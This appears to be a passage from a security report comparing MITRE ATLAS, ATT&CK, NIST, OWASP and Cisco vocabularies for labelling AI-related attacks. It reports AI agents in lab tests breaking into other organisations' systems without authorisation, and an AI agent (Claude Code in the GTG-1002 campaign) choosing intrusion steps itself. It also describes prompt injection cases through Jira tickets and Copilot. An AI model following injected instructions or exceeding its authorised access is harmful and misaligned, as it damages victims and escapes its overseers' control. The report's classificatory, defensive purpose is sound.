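Most of the attackers used Claude for preparation. Only 54 accounts used it for lateral movement, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the score was 0.27, so it explained only about 7% of the variation. Anthropic says in a shorter summary, which IT-Online republished, that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

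The clearest example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the attacker behind an espionage campaign the company disrupted in November 2025. The attacker connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary security testing tools. The agent ran commands, read the results and chose many of the next steps itself. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, although several low-risk accounts used more.

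Guru and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK doesn't yet capture what made GTG-1002 so dangerous. Every action they recorded had an ATT&CK label, but no label showed that an AI agent had linked the actions and decided what to do next. They want MITRE to add "cross-cutting categories" for this behaviour.

These results have several limitations. The labels cover only what people asked Claude to do, so an attacker who moved through a network by hand or with another company's model would not appear in the 6.5%. Guru and colleagues admit that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. Anthropic also devised the score itself, and the score counts the model's contribution to the harm, so attackers who hand most of the work to the model tend to score high. The finding that GTG-1002 was unusually autonomous doesn't depend on the score, but only Anthropic has the full records.

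When Anthropic published the study in June, one of its ATT&CK technique IDs was also already out of date. The study listed Impair Defenses (T1562), which 55% of the accounts used, among the four most common techniques. Version 19 of ATT&CK had replaced T1562 with T1685, according to Hermes Codex, a security reference site.

### Does autonomy need a label?

When MITRE considers a new entry, it asks, among other things, whether defenders would respond to the behaviour differently. Defenders mostly wouldn't change their response to the individual steps of an autonomous attack. For example, a login with a stolen password leaves the same record whether a person or an AI agent entered the password.

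The pace could matter, however. A human intruder has to read each result and think about the next step, which gives an analyst some time to notice. If an agent needs only seconds, the bank may want software that locks a suspicious account without waiting for approval. In *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, Beckwith (2026) advises defenders to pay more attention to the sequence of techniques than to their number. Her article is a vendor's opinion piece, but the advice fits Anthropic's data.

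MITRE has good reason to record how autonomously an AI agent acted, but a technique seems the wrong place for it, because technique labels record what an attacker did, not who chose the step. MITRE could add a field to its campaign records to show whether a person, an agent or both made the decisions. The field would be hard to fill in, because the victim sees only the commands. The company that runs the model can often see who made the decisions, so MITRE would depend on companies such as Anthropic for the evidence.

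*Anthropic LLM ATT&CK Navigator* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, objects that ATLAS already exists and that MITRE should extend it. This is reasonable if ATLAS is the catalogue for everything to do with AI. But GTG-1002's victims were ordinary networks, and their defenders needed the same logs and rules as for any other intruder. Moving the case to ATLAS would split the record of one intrusion between two catalogues because of the tool the attacker used.

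Anthropic said in June that it was discussing the question with MITRE. MITRE's summary of its October release doesn't mention a category for autonomous attacks.

### The AI entries in ATT&CK

MITRE has nevertheless added a good deal about AI to ATT&CK this year. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* describes the additions in version 19, from April. They include:

- **Query Public AI Services (T1682):** the attacker uses a chatbot to research people or organisations to target.
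- **Generate Content (T1683):** the attacker produces material for a fraud or an influence campaign. It has one sub-technique for text and another for audio, images and video.
- **Invisible Unicode:** the attacker hides code in characters that take up space in a file but don't appear on the screen. The same trick can hide a prompt injection in an email.

T1682 has the kind of evidence one expects from ATT&CK. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) cites APT42, an Iranian group that used language models to find official email addresses, and Kimsuky, a North Korean group that used them to choose experts and think tanks to target. The entry is much less useful for detection. MITRE admits that targets can't see much of this activity, and suggests that defenders concentrate on later stages, such as the first attempt to get in.

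Generate Content (T1683) also covers material that people produce by hand. If an analyst labels a phishing email T1683, a reader can't tell from the label whether a model wrote it, so nobody can use the label to count how often attackers use AI. This may be deliberate, because according to Hermes Codex, MITRE thinks AI changes the scale of attacks and the tools behind them more than the attackers' aims.

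This part of ATT&CK overlaps with the ATLAS entries on deepfakes, and ATT&CK is probably the better place for those entries. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing may have a low rating in ATLAS because the fraudsters deceived people, not AI systems, a distinction that doesn't matter in ATT&CK. A fake video call with a finance chief fits Generate Content and Phishing in ATT&CK, whatever software produced the video.

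MITRE also records whole operations that relied on AI. SCYTHE, which sells attack simulation software, counts four new campaigns in ATT&CK version 19, one of them directed by AI. That campaign was GTG-1002's, which Hermes Codex lists as C0062. When Anthropic called for new categories, ATT&CK already had a record of the operation but no identifier for the way the AI agent ran it.

Version 20 added the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes an attack on a Mexican water utility that appears to belong to the same campaign. The attackers used Claude to look for a way from the utility's office network into the systems that control its equipment, but they didn't reach those systems. They also used AI to build a 17,000-line program for stealing credentials and moving through the network.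 Dragos, the security company that investigated, found that the models sped up the use of public methods but didn't create any new techniques for attacking industrial equipment. ATT&CK's existing labels should therefore describe most of what happened.

### Prompt injection gets two numbers

The additions so far concern AI as a tool, but version 20 of ATT&CK also covers attacks on AI. According to Rees's study site, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, the version's nine new techniques and sub-techniques include Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699), both under the Execution tactic. An analyst can now label the attack on the mail assistant from the start of this report without using ATLAS.

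The two catalogues arrange the same attack differently:

| | ATLAS, July 2026 | ATT&CK, version 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection in general | AML.T0051 | – |
| Direct form | Sub-technique | T1699 |
| Indirect form | AML.T0051.001 | T1698 |
| Triggered form | Sub-technique | – |

These small differences could cause trouble. An analyst who knows that somebody injected a prompt, but not how it reached the model, can use a general label in ATLAS but not in ATT&CK. A company that counts techniques but not sub-techniques would count one in ATLAS and two in ATT&CK.

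In July, ATLAS rated indirect prompt injection as only Demonstrated. MITRE added it to ATT&CK in October, although ATT&CK's entry rule excludes techniques known only from tests. If MITRE followed that rule, it must have had evidence of a real attack that the ATLAS label didn't reflect. The attack may have come to light after July, or the ATLAS team may have used a stricter definition. Either way, a company that filters ATLAS for Realized techniques could miss one that MITRE has accepted into ATT&CK.

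### What the other vocabularies are for

ATLAS has more competition as a vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning defines terms for standards writers and researchers. It sorts attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

OWASP writes mainly for developers. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* is the first entry in a list of ten major risks for applications that use language models. The entry describes a vulnerability, which can exist even if nobody attacks it. It also includes cases in which a user triggers unexpected behaviour by accident, which would not be attacks in ATLAS.

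Cisco published its Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework in December 2025. It combines attacks on AI systems and harmful output, such as dangerous instructions, in one taxonomy. Its structure is close to that of ATLAS, with attackers' objectives at the top and techniques and sub-techniques below them. Its scope is wider, which should suit red teams that test chatbots for both data theft and harmful output. Cisco sells AI security products, so its competitors may be reluctant to adopt its terms.

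| Vocabulary | Main use | What one entry describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ATLAS | Recording and planning for attacks on AI | Something an attacker does |
| Cisco's framework | Classifying security and safety risks together | An attacker's objective, or a way of reaching it |
| NIST's taxonomy | Agreeing on terms | A class of attack |
| OWASP's list | Building safer applications | A weakness in an application |

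Companies also have their own lists. CrowdStrike has a taxonomy of prompt injection methods, although it takes part in the project that extends ATLAS. A company that builds filters needs finer categories than a shared catalogue provides, so having its own taxonomy doesn't necessarily mean it rejects ATLAS. But if an alert named only CrowdStrike's category, the customer would have another term to translate.

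### One attack in three vocabularies

A research exercise from June 2025 shows what can get lost between these vocabularies. Researchers at Cato Networks, a security company, attacked an AI agent through Jira Service Management, which companies use to handle support requests. In the attack, an outsider files a support ticket containing instructions for the agent. When an employee uses the agent to process the ticket, the agent follows the instructions with its internal access, and the outsider can reach company data. PromptRiskDB, an independent copy of ATLAS data, includes the case.

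The first two ATLAS labels below come from the case's record. The remaining labels are suggestions.

| Step | ATLAS | NIST | OWASP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ticket brings the instructions into the company | AML.T0093 | – | – |
| The agent follows them | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt Injection (LLM01) |
| The agent uses its tools for the outsider | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | – | Excessive Agency (LLM06) |
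| The outsider gets company data | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Privacy compromise, as the attacker's goal | Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) |

An analyst investigating the attack would do best with ATLAS, which has a label for each step. AML.T0093 covers instructions that arrive through a public-facing application, so the analyst would know to start with the ticket form. OWASP has no entry for that step because the form worked as intended.

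The developer who has to fix the agent would learn more from OWASP's label, "Excessive Agency", which means that the agent had more tools, permissions or freedom than its job required. The ATLAS label means that the agent used a tool, but not that it should never have had the tool.

Indirect prompt injection translates well between ATLAS and NIST. According to IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection*, NIST's definition depends on an attacker who can supply material that the model will take in, such as a PDF or a web page, which closely matches the ATLAS definition in MITRE's *Indirect*. The other steps of an attack translate poorly because NIST has no sequence of labels for them.

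NIST does make the attacker's purpose clearer. Zenity Labs describes another ATLAS case study, in which an attacker uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant to give an employee false bank details for a supplier. The Jira attack compromises privacy, while the Copilot attack compromises integrity because the attacker changes Copilot's answer. OWASP labels both attacks LLM01. ATLAS shows the difference only when an analyst labels what happened after the injection.

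Translating in the other direction can be impossible. If a company's records contain 100 findings under LLM01, some may be direct injections, some indirect, and some accidents by ordinary users. Nobody could convert that total into ATLAS numbers without rereading the findings. ATT&CK at least separates direct from indirect injection.

### When the agent is the intruder

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents in their own security tests had entered other organisations' systems. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those organisations, and neither company had authorised it.

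ATT&CK can describe much of what such an agent does. If the agent uses a stolen password, ATT&CK labels the technique Valid Accounts, and the victim's staff need the same records to detect it as they would with a human criminal. ATLAS fits less well because it covers attacks on AI systems, and an agent can break into a company without anyone having attacked the agent.

Neither catalogue makes it clear who the adversary is. There are at least three answers:

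- **The laboratory.** Its staff started the test and are responsible for the consequences. But they didn't choose the victim, so a record that listed the laboratory beside Volt Typhoon would be badly misleading.
- **The agent.** It chose the actions, and the victim experienced them as an attack. This is the most practical answer during an investigation, when nobody yet knows who is behind the intrusion. It becomes awkward afterwards, because the same model may be doing harmless work for thousands of other customers.
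- **Nobody.** The intrusion was an accident in a badly controlled test. That may be fair to the people who ran it, but it would leave the incident out of a catalogue of adversary behaviour, even though the next victim could learn from it.

A sensible compromise would be to use ATT&CK labels for the actions and record blame in a separate field. Defenders already label actions before they know who the intruder is, and an ATT&CK campaign doesn't have to belong to a named group. MITRE would still need to mark such records clearly so that nobody counts an accident as espionage.

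ATLAS would have a similar problem with its case studies, which are classified as either incidents or exercises. A laboratory's test that escapes into another company's network fits both categories, because the laboratory was running an exercise but the other company's network was actually breached.

OWASP has an easier job because it lists weaknesses, which can exist without an adversary. Its Excessive Agency entry covers damage done by an agent, whether the agent made a mistake or somebody manipulated it. OWASP's separate list for AI agents, published in December 2025, includes an entry called Rogue Agents. These labels help a company decide which permissions to remove, but they don't show the victim which computers the agent entered or in what order.

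Anthropic's risk score also suits this situation better than a catalogue of adversaries does, although it was designed for human users. The score adds its parts together so that it stays meaningful when one of them is zero. Anthropic gives the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally gets an AI tool to produce an exploit that can spread by itself. If the parts were multiplied, the lack of intent would reduce the score to zero, however dangerous the exploit was. An agent that breaks into a company with no identifiable intent raises the same difficulty.

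### Complements or competitors?

MITRE presents the catalogues as complementary. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense says that traditional security models remain essential but don't fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. The Jira example partly supports this view. An investigator, a developer and a standards writer need different information, so OWASP and NIST can continue alongside ATLAS without much conflict.

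ATLAS and ATT&CK are closer competitors, because both label an attacker's actions for much the same analysts. The network effect that helped ATT&CK spread now favours adding AI attacks to ATT&CK. A bank's detection tools, reports and coverage maps already use ATT&CK numbers, so the bank can add prompt injection to all of them at its next update as T1698. To use the ATLAS number AML.T0051.001 instead, it may first have to persuade a supplier to support another catalogue.

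Anthropic also used ATT&CK to label its findings on how people misuse an AI model. It published some of the findings with Verizon in a widely read annual report on data breaches, and asked MITRE to extend ATT&CK. This is only weak evidence against ATLAS, since most of the accounts Anthropic studied were attacking ordinary computers. The prompt injection entries are stronger evidence, because MITRE itself added an attack on AI to ATT&CK.

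ATLAS would still have plenty to cover. ATT&CK is unlikely to include techniques known only from research, such as reconstructing a model's training data from its answers, and few network defenders need an entry for practising an attack on a stand-in model. People who design or test AI systems need both kinds of entry. Attacks will most likely appear first in ATLAS and get an ATT&CK number once criminals use them, which would leave ATLAS as a specialist supplement for most security teams.

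Covering the same technique in both ATLAS and ATT&CK could work well if MITRE links the entries. MITRE's July data file already connects ATLAS tactics to their ATT&CK counterparts, and a link between ATLAS's AML.T0051.001 and ATT&CK's T1698 would let software treat the two labels as one. Without that link, two analysts at the same bank could label the same hidden instruction differently, and a search for either number would miss the cases filed under the other.
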